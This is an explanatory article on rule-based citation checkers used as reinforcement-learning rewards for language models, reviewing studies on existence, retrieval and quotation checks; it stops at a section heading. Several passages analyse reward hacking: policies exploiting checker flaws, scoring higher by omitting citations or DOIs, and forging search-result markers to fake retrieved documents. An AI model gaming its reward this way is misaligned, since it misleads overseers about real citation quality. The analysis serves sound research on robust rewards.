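# Fixed rule-based checkers as training rewards for citations in language models

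## What a citation checker does during training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search engines, can cite sources for what they write, but some citations point to works that do not exist, and others to real works that do not support the sentence. Developers can train a model to cite better through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A citation checker, often called a verifier in research papers, is a program that computes the reward from an answer's citations without human review. The simplest kind contains no trained model. It looks up information, compares strings and applies written rules.

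### Five questions about a citation

Take an invented case. Someone asks a model with a search tool why the town of Saltmere closed its trams, and the model answers:

> According to Hale's history of the coastal tramways, Saltmere closed its trams in 1953 because repairs cost too much. The transport survey of 1952 shows that ridership had halved since the war. The council called the network "a burden no ratepayer should carry" in its minutes. The Courier reported that the new buses carried more passengers in their first year than the trams had in their last.

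It reads well, but all four citations are bad. Hale's history does not exist. The survey exists, and the search tool could have found it, but the model never opened it. The model opened the minutes, but they contain the phrase "a burden on the ratepayer", not the words it quoted. It also opened the Courier article, which reports that the town bought twelve buses but gives no passenger figures.

Each of these failures needs its own test. A checker has to test whether the source exists, whether the model retrieved it, whether it contains the quotation, and whether it supports the claim. Suppose a checker gives a quarter of a point for every citation that passes all the tests it runs. If it tests only for existence, the Saltmere answer scores 0.75. Adding the retrieval test lowers the score to 0.5, and adding the quotation test lowers it to 0.25. The score falls to zero, which is the correct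 score, only when the checker also tests for support.

The first three tests are mechanical. In *HERALD*, an audit of rewards for models that search, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) define the first two failures by set membership. A citation is fake if its identifier is outside the fixed collection of documents, and unretrieved if it is in the collection but not among the passages that the search returned. They add that membership is easy to test but does not establish that the source supports the claim. Checking support requires something closer to reading. Rules can do part of this check, and for the rest researchers usually use an entailment model, which is trained to estimate whether one text follows from another.

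There is a fifth question, and the finished answer gives no clue to it: did the answer depend on the source? Suppose the Courier article had given the passenger figures after all. The model might still have written the sentence from what it absorbed in its original training, then hung the article on it afterwards. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, concede that their method makes no attempt to guarantee that the evidence was the reason for the claim. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, test for dependence by deleting text. They compare how probable the model finds its own statement $r$ when it sees only the cited sentences $E$, and when it sees the whole context $C$ with those sentences removed:

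$$\text{Reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The reward is high when the cited sentences are enough to support the statement and the statement becomes improbable without them. Choosing citations by this score and then training on the choices raised citation F1 by up to 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, a set of questions about long documents. Citation F1 combines whether statements have support and whether each citation contributes to it. A fact that the model has memorized stays probable without its source, so a sound citation for it would score low.

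The five questions don't cover whether the claim is true. Menick and colleagues found with GopherCite, the question-answering model they built at DeepMind, that a supported answer can be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted an article on the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

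### From score to update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing outputs. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy, along with any searches that led to it. The policy learns about citing only from the scores its rollouts get, without seeing correct answers.

The usual procedure for turning scores into learning is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and lets the policy's other answers to the same question set the expectation. One step goes like this:

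1. Sample $G$ answers to one question from the current policy.
2. Run the checker on each answer, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each reward.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. Adjust the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

Steps three and four make up the advantage formula:

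$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers the Saltmere question four times, with four citations in each answer. The first is the answer above. In the fourth, every citation exactly quotes a passage the model retrieved, but only one of the four citations supports its sentence. The table shows the group's scores with the three mechanical tests alone and then with the support test added.

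| Answer | Score, three tests | Advantage | Score, support test added | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Second | 0.25 | −0.82 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +1.41 |
| Fourth | 1 | +1.63 | 0.25 | 0 |

With three tests, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.31, so the fourth answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.31, or roughly 1.63. The update pushes the policy towards citing real, retrieved passages and quoting them carefully, whether or not they bear on the claim. With the support test included, the same answer scores exactly the group's average and contributes nothing to the update. The policy is instead pushed towards the third answer, which contributed nothing under the three tests.

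The formula removes the scale of the scores, so only their order and relative spacing affect the advantages. Rewards of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 would give the same advantages as the first column. When every answer in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero (in practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero), and the question provides no training signal. The signal can be missing for most of a run. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 137 of 150 training steps carried no signal when the reward depended only on a model's final decision and ignored the reasons it cited.

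For the last step, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a simplified form of the update:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y_i$ to question $q$. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction of parameter change that makes the answer more likely. Training moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the advantage, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative. The full procedure also discourages large changes to the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and a penalty (the KL term) grows as the policy moves away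 from a reference copy of the model.

Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, while *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026), which trained English and Hindi dialogue models to cite, used four.

### Frozen, deterministic, label-free, rule-based

It is easy to run these four words together, since the simplest checkers have all four properties. They come apart quickly.

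A checker is frozen if its scoring rules stay the same throughout training. It is deterministic if it always gives the same input the same score. It is label-free if it can score a training example without human annotation or a reference answer for that example. It is rule-based if it consists of lookups, string comparisons and explicit rules, with no trained parameters.

An entailment model with fixed weights has the first three properties but not the last, because nobody can read its weights and tell which sentences will pass. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used one as the checker when training models in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. Their checker, a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, estimates the probability that the retrieved passages support a sentence, and the basic reward is the share of an answer's sentences that score above a threshold. They needed no reference answers,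 because the checker compares each sentence with the retrieved passages.

Other checkers are rule-based and need labels. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a model to find the paper that belongs at a given point in a scholarly text, with an all-or-nothing reward for matching the published author's own citation. The check only compares two identifiers, but it needs the correct one as a label. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) computed part of its reward from overlapping runs of words between the model's reasoning and its source material. That calculation uses no model, but it needs annotations marking which passages are evidence and which are distractors.

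| Checker | Frozen | Deterministic | Label-free | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of a cited identifier among the retrieved passages | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entailment model with fixed weights | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Comparison with a gold citation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Lookup on the live web | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Chatbot that samples its verdict | yes | no | yes | no |

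A checker that looks up citations on the live web can give different results during training even though its code stays the same. If a page disappears overnight, the checker will reject a citation it accepted the day before. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by auditing against a fixed index.

A single reward can also combine checks that need labels with checks that don't. The base reward in Liu and colleagues' audit tests for fake and unretrieved citations without labels, but its terms for answer quality and grounding use gold answers and annotated evidence. So "label-free" is best applied to individual checks, because it is often only partly true of a whole reward.

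*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, describes the standard set-up as a comparison with an answer key or a set of software tests. Citations have an advantage over mathematics, where computed rewards became well known, because the cited document comes with the answer and serves much of the purpose of a key that someone would otherwise have to write.

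### How computed rewards came to citations

GopherCite, by Menick and colleagues, already used a rule-based checker to supplement human judgment. The model wrote its claim, the document's title and a quotation in a fixed syntax that a program could parse. During reinforcement learning, an answer lost a fixed amount of reward if the title matched no document in the prompt, if the quotation did not occur word for word in the source (ignoring capitalization), or if the quotation was empty or too short. Human raters judged whether the quotation supported the claim. They compared pairs of answers, and 33,242 of these comparisons were used to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The model that wrote the answers was then trained using these predictions as a reward. The finished system, which also used the reward model to pick the best of many samples,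 gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of the questions in a filtered set of factual queries and 67% in a set that called for explanations.

By 2024, citations could be scored without a human judge. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an off-the-shelf entailment model to check whether the cited passages support each sentence and whether each citation contributes to that support. Each check gave a reward of plus or minus 0.2 at the exact spot it concerned, such as the closing bracket of a citation. A third reward, for correctness, compared the answer with a list of key facts from the dataset, so training still required labeled data. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, with PPO and also by fine-tuning it on its own best-scoring samples. With both methods combined, it outperformed ChatGPT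 on average on all three question sets, by 0.9% to 10.6%. Fine-grained rewards worked better than a single overall score in almost all cases.

GRPO began with a learned scorer. *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model to score each answer, and one variant kept retraining that model as the policy improved, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used only rules for mathematics, code and logic, with equally weighted rewards for a correct final answer and for the required format. It left out neural reward models because they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the computed reward rises but the quality it stands for does not, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates everything else. The first model trained this way went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a well-known mathematics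 competition.

By 2026, citation researchers had adopted the recipe and were using GRPO to train models with quite different kinds of computed citation rewards. Some of the rules are very simple. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, for example, gives its heaviest penalty for a citation number higher than the number of passages supplied, which a program can detect by comparing two integers.

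### Why fix the rule, and what goes wrong

The argument for a fixed rule begins with the number of answers to be scored. The first DeepSeek-R1 run scored 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, more than five million in all. Human raters could not have scored that many (GopherCite's whole reward model was trained on about 33,000 comparisons). Even a small entailment model would use a lot of compute at that scale, while a string comparison uses almost none.

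Repeatability is equally important because, with a fixed checker, a rising reward means that the policy has changed. If the checker changes too, comparing a score from step 100 with one from step 1,000 requires rescoring the old answers.

Researchers can also inspect the reward directly. Liu and colleagues took logged answers, changed one thing at a time (for example, replacing a retrieved source with one the model had never seen), and recomputed the reward to see whether the damaged answer scored higher than the original. Because they were studying only three rules, they could test all eight combinations before any training.

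The serious objection is that a policy can learn a fixed rule from its scores, without access to the code. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including bad answers that pass (false positives). They report a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The policy solved only 0.6% of the problems by the end, compared with 85.6% under a checker without this flaw. When a flaw of this sort produced a reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

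That last detail makes determinism part of the problem, because a policy learns to exploit a flaw more easily when it is rewarded every time than when it is rewarded only occasionally. The fourth Saltmere answer is an example: it quotes an irrelevant passage exactly, so it gets full marks from the three mechanical tests on every attempt. Adding an entailment model fixes this flaw but introduces others. Pham and colleagues found that policies trained on support scores can start copying sentences from the passages.

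Abandoning a fixed checker is not clearly better, though. DeepSeek had tried retraining the scorer and decided against it, and a learned scorer has its own flaws that the policy can exploit. The objection seems strongest against a fixed checker that nobody has tested. A fixed checker's flaws do not change during training. That is bad if the policy exploits them, but it also lets engineers look for them before training begins.

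## Checking that a cited source exists

To check that a cited source exists, a program has to find the reference in the model's text, work out which database record it was meant to match, and decide how much of a mismatch to allow. All three steps affect the reward.

The most complete example is Goyal's 2026 Stanford course report, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. Goyal trained a small open model to cite medical papers from memory and rewarded it for references that a program could find in scholarly databases. Goyal hypothesized that language models have already memorized many correct references, but that their original training doesn't reward them for producing those instead of plausible inventions. The program is a Python version of CheckIfExist, a free web tool for authors and reviewers that Abbonato introduced in *CheckIfExist* (2026).

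### From reference to verdict

Goyal's checker handles an answer in six steps:

1. It extracts the references. One parser looks for a heading such as "References" and reads the numbered list below it. Another finds the bracketed numbers in the text, which show which sentences carry a citation.
2. It looks in a cache of earlier verdicts. If several answers to a question cite the same paper, only the first one costs a database query.
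3. If the reference has a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper), the program asks the registry CrossRef which paper it belongs to. A matching title gives a confidence of 100, and a different title gives 50, which is too low to pass.
4. If there is no DOI, or the lookup fails, it searches CrossRef and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, by title and author.
5. It scores each record that the searches return.
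6. It accepts the reference if the best record has a title similarity above 70 and an overall score of at least 70.

The score in step five is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2t + a}{3} + y + 0.3\,j$$

Here $t$, $a$ and $j$ measure how similar the titles, authors and journals are, from 0 to 100. The year bonus $y$ is 40 for the right year, 15 if it is one year off, 5 if it is two years off, and otherwise zero. For each similarity, the program takes the higher of two measures. One is the share of distinct words that the two strings have in common. The other uses the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other:

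$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{lev}(u, v)}{\max(|u|, |v|)}$$

A perfect match earns 100 + 40 + 30 = 170 points, which the program caps at 100 for a CrossRef record and 90 for an OpenAlex record. The threshold is only 70, so a reference can contain several errors and still pass. The table shows the uncapped scores for four invented cases.

| Reference | Title | Authors | Year bonus | Journal | Score | Verdict |
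|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in every field | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 170 | valid |
| Real title and year, wrong authors and journal | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 107 | valid |
| Real title, everything else wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 | invalid |
| Invented paper, title close to a real one, same year | 86 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 97 | valid |

For the last row, suppose the model invents "Treatment of irritable bowel syndrome in adults" and the database holds "Treatment of irritable bowel syndrome in children". Seven edits over 49 characters give a similarity of 86. The invented paper passes even though the two have no author in common, because the year bonus more than makes up for that. Medical titles are formulaic, so this sort of collision is plausible.

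Abbonato's formula is stricter about authors than Goyal's. When the titles match but the authors don't, it subtracts half the amount by which the author score falls short of 100, so a perfect title with entirely wrong authors gets 50, before a further penalty for the mismatch. The original tool also compares author lists across three databases and flags names that look fabricated. Goyal calls the changes to the tool minor, but judging by the two published formulas, the change to author scoring is significant.

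### The training run

Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using GRPO with four answers per question. The training questions were 1,479 items from COVID-QA that call for a synthesis of the literature. For testing, the model answered 40 questions from another medical set, MedAESQA, four times each, which gives 160 answers per checkpoint. The reward was

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

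where $N$ is the number of references, $k$ the number of sentences without a citation and $|S|$ the number of all sentences. An answer with no references gets −1. An answer with ten references, three of them valid, and two uncited sentences out of ten gets (3 − 14)/10 − 0.02 = −1.12.

| Checkpoint | Mean reward | References rejected | References per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.56 | 85.5% | 7.2 |
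| Step 250 | −1.46 | 81.6% | 7.6 |
| Step 500 | −1.46 | 81.0% | 7.3 |
| Step 750 | −1.31 | 76.7% | 7.7 |
| Step 1,000 | −1.33 | 77.8% | 7.6 |
| Step 1,250 | −1.38 | 79.2% | 7.5 |
| Step 1,479 | −1.41 | 79.7% | 7.7 |

The share of fabricated references, as judged by the checker, fell by 8.8 percentage points up to step 750 and then crept back up. Goyal suspected that the shrinking learning rate had stalled progress and held it constant from step 750 (the last three rows), but the model still did not improve. The worsening after step 750 is too small to be statistically significant, although a smaller model with three billion parameters also performed best at that step. Goyal favors the explanation that many small updates gradually erode the model's memory of real references, but the experiment does not test this.

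The counts are less encouraging than the percentages. Across the 160 test answers, accepted references rose from 168 to 287, while rejected ones fell only from about 990 to 945. The trained model improved more by adding real references than by removing false ones. If the checker is right, more than three in four of its references would still be impossible for a reader to find.

The improvement is probably real. Goyal's significance test treats all 160 answers as independent, even though they include four answers to each question, but a cruder test that avoids this problem also supports the result. The reward rose on 30 of the 40 questions, and a split at least that lopsided in either direction would occur by chance about once in 450 tries. The size of the gain is less certain. Goyal picked the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions, which favors a checkpoint that scored well by luck,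 and by the final checkpoint the gain had shrunk to 5.8 points. This is also a student project with a single random seed, and it used the same checker for training and evaluation, so the scores would also have improved if the policy had learned to satisfy the checker without citing real papers.

Size did more than training did. The checker rejected only 68.5% of the references from an untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

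### Citing nothing would have scored higher

Goyal set the reward for an uncited answer at −1 so that the model could not avoid the penalties by citing nothing. Arithmetic shows that this doesn't work for a model this weak.

Let $p$ be the share of an answer's references that the checker accepts. The main term of the reward is

$$p - 2(1 - p) = 3p - 2$$

which is greater than −1 only if $p$ is greater than one third. Below that, an answer scores better with no references at all. The penalty for uncited sentences raises the bar slightly, to 37% at most.

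Before training, the checker accepted 14.5% of the references, so the formula predicts a main term of 3 × 0.145 − 2 = −1.565. The measured reward was −1.564. At the best checkpoint, the predicted reward is −1.30 and the measured reward −1.31. Both are well below −1. The model would have gained 0.56 if it had stopped citing, more than twice the 0.26 it gained from 750 steps of training. Even the 70-billion-parameter model, with 31.5% of its references accepted, falls just short of the break-even point.

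GRPO would have reinforced an uncited answer if the policy had produced one. For example, a group might contain three answers with ten references each, of which zero, one and two are valid, and a fourth answer with no references. Ignoring uncited sentences in the first three, the rewards are −2, −1.7, −1.4 and −1. The uncited answer gets an advantage of about +1.42, while the best cited answer gets only +0.34. A few such groups could have started to push the policy towards omitting references altogether.

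The model did not learn to leave out its references. The number per answer stayed between 7.2 and 7.7 throughout the run, probably because the model almost never produced an answer without references, and GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. The exploit was still available. A floor below −2.1 would have removed it, but an answer full of invented references would then have scored higher than an honest answer with none.

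A milder version of the exploit is to cite very little. The main term is a ratio, so one valid reference scores the same as ten. An answer of ten sentences with a single safe citation scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, close to the maximum.

### What the audit found

Goyal was alert to tricks of this kind and audited the best checkpoint in six ways. Four of the checks looked for crude padding, and none of them found a change:

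- The five most reused references made up 1.6% of all citations both before and after training.
- Duplicates within an answer stayed near 10%.
- The numbers in the text always matched the reference list.
- No sentence carried four or more citations.

The fifth check covered the answers with a positive reward. Before training, they had 2.5 references on average, against 7.2 for all answers, so they had scored well by citing little. At step 750 they had 7.5, close to the overall average of 7.7. Goyal treats this as one of the two most decisive results, but only three of the 160 answers (1.9%) had a positive reward before training, and only four (2.5%) did after.

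The sixth check is more robust. The share of answers that had every reference rejected, the lowest score, fell from 39% to 28%, and this drop accounts for most of the gain.

The largest change in the model's behavior was a drop in the share of references that included a DOI, from 54% before training to 14% at step 750. Goyal interprets this as more careful citing, which has some merit because an invented DOI can send a reader to the wrong paper. But the audit does not settle whether that interpretation is right. If a reference has a real title but a DOI that belongs to another paper, the checker gives it a failing score of 50. Without the DOI, the same reference goes to the title search, where it may well pass. The model could therefore raise its reward by leaving out DOIs, without recalling any additional papers.

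Goyal's example on irritable bowel syndrome shows how much leaving out DOIs might matter. The untrained model gave eight references, all with DOIs, and six failed, four of them because the DOI did not match the title. The trained model gave nine references without DOIs, and five passed. Some of those five were better choices, including a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. To separate the effect of better choices from the effect of formatting, one could delete the DOIs from the untrained model's references and rerun the checker. Any improvement would be due to formatting.

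The model also drifted towards famous papers. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the test answers rose from 68 to 89. This can help, since landmark papers are often good sources, but it made citations less relevant on narrow questions. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject. After training, it cited better-known work on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward fell more on this question than on any other, but nothing in the reward discourages the drift, and a model that cited the same ten famous papers in every answer would get full marks.

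### How much a clean test proves

Goyal calls the reward "unspoofable" and reports that the checker had no false positives and a false-negative rate of about 7.7% in a test on 47 references of known status. The checker accepted 35 of them and rejected 12.

If the checker accepted no fabricated references, the test contained at most 12 of them, because the checker rejected only 12 references. A checker that accepts a share $f$ of fabricated references would catch 12 out of 12 with probability $(1-f)^{12}$, which stays above 5% until $f$ reaches about 22%. At 95% confidence, then, the test is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 22%. The real bound is probably looser, because a false-negative rate of 7.7% implies that about three of the 12 were genuine, which leaves nine fabricated references and a bound of 28%.

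The checker's false-positive rate matters more than usual here because so many of the model's references were bad. If the checker accepted 5% of fabricated references, about 50 of the 168 references it accepted before training would have been fabricated. If it accepted 14.5%, all 168 could have been. The second case is extreme, but catching 12 out of 12 fabricated references in the test rules out neither. A useful test would need several hundred fabricated references, preferably written by the model itself. Even 300 without a mistake would lower the upper limit on the false-positive rate only to 1%.

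False negatives look worse in an independent test of the original web tool. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran CheckIfExist and four similar tools on 104 hand-checked references from three scholarly documents. CheckIfExist caught 31 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 34 of the 71 good ones (48%). The other tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53. Badalova and Mayr blame errors in extracting references from PDFs, gaps in the databases and restricted database access. Extraction errors should be less of a problem in training, where the answers are plain text with a numbered list.

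Goyal's reward depends heavily on how often the checker rejects real references. If it rejects 7.7% of them, a model whose references are all real gets a main term of 0.77 on average. If it rejects 48%, the same model averages −0.44, and about 64% of a model's references must be real before citing scores higher than not citing.

### Near misses

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure which errors citation checkers miss, and in all of them wholly invented papers are comparatively easy to catch. In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) took 982 real physics references, left some alone, changed small details in others, and had a language model rewrite the rest into papers that don't exist. Their system searches several databases and then has a language model compare the reference with the closest record. Its F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, was 98.3 out of 100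 on the invented papers and 81.7 on the altered details.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested their own rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, on 341 ChatGPT-written references that earlier researchers had checked by hand. It caught all 139 invented works and 10 of the 13 real works with a wrong title, but only 3 of the 12 with the wrong authors. The tool finds the real paper by its title and then accepts the record without checking the authors again. Goyal's formula has the same weakness.

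How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. A developer who only wants traceable citations might forgive one wrong word in a title, since a reader can usually still find the paper. Kim and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of a hallucinated citation, and that the ranking of checkers changes with the definition. A string comparison that forgives small errors, though, can't distinguish a misremembered title from an invented one that resembles a real one. Kim and colleagues give "Attention Is All You Want" as an example of a near miss, one word away from the title of a famous paper on language models. Its similarity to the real title is above 80, so it would pass Goyal's title threshold.

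The errors may also become harder to catch as models improve. Bibtex-updater caught 99% of the faulty references from GPT-3.5 but only 84% of those from GPT-4, which invented fewer papers and more often gave a real paper the wrong authors. If training shifts a model's errors in the same way, a checker will miss a larger share of them as training goes on.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter matching. It requires a reference's title, authors, venue and identifier to be consistent with what a search finds, allowing for variants in names and for preprints that were later published. In the paper's case studies, this caught a subtly altered title and a wrong author name that other tools had missed. On 3,356 references from real manuscripts and scholarly platforms, the system missed 23 of the 467 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 good ones. It uses language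 models to read the references and judge the matches, so it is not rule-based, and it takes about 11 seconds to check ten references.

Tests on clean data can make a checker look more reliable than it is. Shi and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It flagged none of the 3,586 good references in the set built from clean database entries, but 1,379 of 2,889 in the real-world set.

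### Works outside the index, and lookups that fail

A work can exist even if the checker finds no record of it. Goyal's checker wrongly rejected some papers with short titles, conference proceedings and preprints that exist only on arXiv. It also counted a web page from the Gastrointestinal Society as fabricated, because scholarly databases don't index web pages. In the Saltmere example, the council minutes and the newspaper article would probably fail for the same reason, although both are real. Kim and colleagues excluded books, book chapters and websites, about 32% of the original collection, from their ChatGPT references because checkers of this kind can't find them.

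In training, such gaps consistently push the policy away from citing books, reports and web pages and towards citing journal articles. That may be harmless for a medical model, but it would steer a model that answers questions about local history or law away from the best sources.

Searching more databases helps only if the program combines their results sensibly. Kim and colleagues searched CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv for the references in their main development set, and applied three rules to the same search results.

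| Accept a reference if its title is in | Bad references caught | Good references rejected |
|---|---|---|
| all three databases | 84% | 73% |
| at least two | 42% | 20% |
| at least one | 25% | 5% |

None of these rules would make a good reward. The strictest rejects most real papers, because each database is missing different ones. The most lenient, which is closest to Goyal's two-database checker, misses three quarters of the bad references. Many of the bad references in this benchmark are real papers with altered details, so the lenient rule would do better on a model that mostly invents whole papers. Bibtex-updater combines the lenient rule with tests for contradictions between the reference and the record it finds. It catches 82% of the bad references and rejects 5% of the good ones. Kim and colleagues warn that they developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so its results are an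 upper bound.

Databases also go down or change their terms. During Kim and colleagues' evaluation, Semantic Scholar, a third large index, refused every request made with their access key, and OpenAlex had started requiring a key earlier in the year. A checker that treats a refused request as "no record found" will reject citations during an outage whether or not the sources exist. If an outage affects all four answers in a GRPO group equally, they get the same score and the training step is wasted. If it starts partway through a group, the policy learns to prefer whichever answers were checked first. A cache can make this worse, because papers already looked up still pass while new ones fail, which rewards the policy for citing the same papers again.

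A checker should allow a third verdict, "undecided", besides "valid" and "invalid". Kim and colleagues count a DOI as false only if the DOI service replies that it doesn't exist. A timeout, a block or a server error leaves the DOI undecided. In training, the program could retry undecided references later or leave them out of $N$.

A local copy of the databases avoids outages and makes the checker deterministic. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) can run offline on an ordinary laptop and check a paper's references in seconds. A local copy also avoids the databases' rate limits. CheckIfExist spaces its queries 0.8 seconds apart in batch mode to respect those limits, so the 31 or so references in one of Goyal's groups would take 25 seconds. Goyal's whole training step took about 60 seconds, and that was after dropping Semantic Scholar, whose rate limits had been slowing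 the run. However, working offline reduces coverage. HalluCiteChecker's local databases cover computational linguistics, computer science and arXiv, and in Badalova and Mayr's test it missed 15 of the 33 problematic references and wrongly flagged 20 of the 71 good ones.

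## Checking that the source was retrieved and the quotation is in it

Citations are much easier to check when the model searches before it answers. The checker can compare each citation with the list of documents the search tool fetched, instead of querying an outside database. It also has the text of those documents, so it can search them for the quotations.

### Comparing citations with the search log

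The retrieval check takes four steps:

1. The search program gives every document it returns an identifier, and stores the identifier, title, address and text in a log.
2. The checker extracts the identifiers that the answer cites.
3. It rewrites both sets of identifiers in a standard form.
4. It accepts a citation if its identifier is in the log.

In the Saltmere answer, the transport survey fails at step four because the model never retrieved it. The invented history fails the same step, since a model can't retrieve a source that doesn't exist. If a model may cite only sources it retrieved, there is no need to check separately that each source exists.

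Step three is trivial if the search program assigns short numbers as identifiers. Web addresses take more care because the same page can appear with or without "www", a final slash or a tracking tag. Cutting off everything after the question mark removes the tracking tags, but on some sites that part of the address holds the article number, so the checker would treat every article on the site as the same page.

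The model also must not be able to tamper with the log. During a rollout, the model's words and the search results form one text, with markers around the results. If the checker finds the results by looking for the markers, a model can write the markers itself and put an invented document between them. *SEEDS* (2026), which trained a model to choose which search results to open, prevents this by computing the reward only from text that the search environment inserted. If the documents in the text don't match the model's recorded choices, the program gives no bonus for choosing well, only the reward for a correct answer.

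Some designs prevent the model from citing a source it hasn't retrieved, so no penalty is needed. *ATTRICITE* lets the model finish only by selecting a paper it has already retrieved. That works when the whole answer is one citation. In longer texts the model writes its references freely, and the developer has to decide how much to penalize a bad one. The reward in *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a model to write long research reports, includes the share of cited identifiers that occur in the store of retrieved snippets. If four of an answer's five identifiers are in the store, it gets 0.8 for this part.

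### InternReviewer's zero tolerance

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, used a much harsher rule. They trained one model to write peer reviews of computer science papers and another to write the authors' replies. Both models search a local index of 593,092 arXiv papers, and each result contains a title, an arXiv identifier, the authors and a summary. A reference counts as grounded only if its title and identifier match a single record in the search log. One ungrounded reference lowers the reward for the whole rollout by 1.0, because they reason that a single fabricated reference ruins a review's credibility.

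The table shows the average score on this term for 1,000 test cases. All the models had the same search tool.

| Model | Reviews | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.78 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −0.66 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.46 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B before training | −0.82 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The average reward can be above zero only if an answer without ungrounded references receives a positive reward. When that reward was +1, the share of reviews without such references rose from about 9% to 93%.

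This is a large change, and there is little reason to doubt that the trained models learned to cite what they had found. It is less clear evidence about fabrication, because the score Su and colleagues label "Hallucination" counts a famous paper cited correctly from memory as a failure, just like an invented one. The table doesn't separate the two, so the commercial models may have invented far fewer references than their scores suggest. The test measure is also the training reward. Su and colleagues still saw occasional fabricated citations or misattributed claims in the outputs, and they call for a separate measure to detect them.

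Human annotators preferred the trained model's reviews to human-written ones in 85% of comparisons, compared with 80% for the same model before training. They preferred GPT-5.2's reviews in 90%, despite its poor grounding. Every published win rate is a multiple of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per model. If so, the gain from 80% to 85% reflects a difference of one comparison.

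The grounding score also improved more slowly than the other rule-based parts of the reward. The models learned the required headings, the right number of searches and consistent reference numbering within about 100 steps, while the grounding score kept rising for most of the roughly 800-step run. Su and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning which claims the retrieved papers can support. The all-or-nothing rule may also have contributed. They sampled eight answers per prompt, and if each has a 9% chance of being clean, 46% of groups contain no clean answer. Every answer in those groups gets the same grounding score, whether it has one bad reference or five. A graded reward like *DR Tulu*'s would have given the answers with one bad reference a higher score.

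A local index made this training practical. Searching arXiv's online service took 6.7 seconds per request, and the local copy took 0.014.

### What counts as retrieved, and when the tool fails

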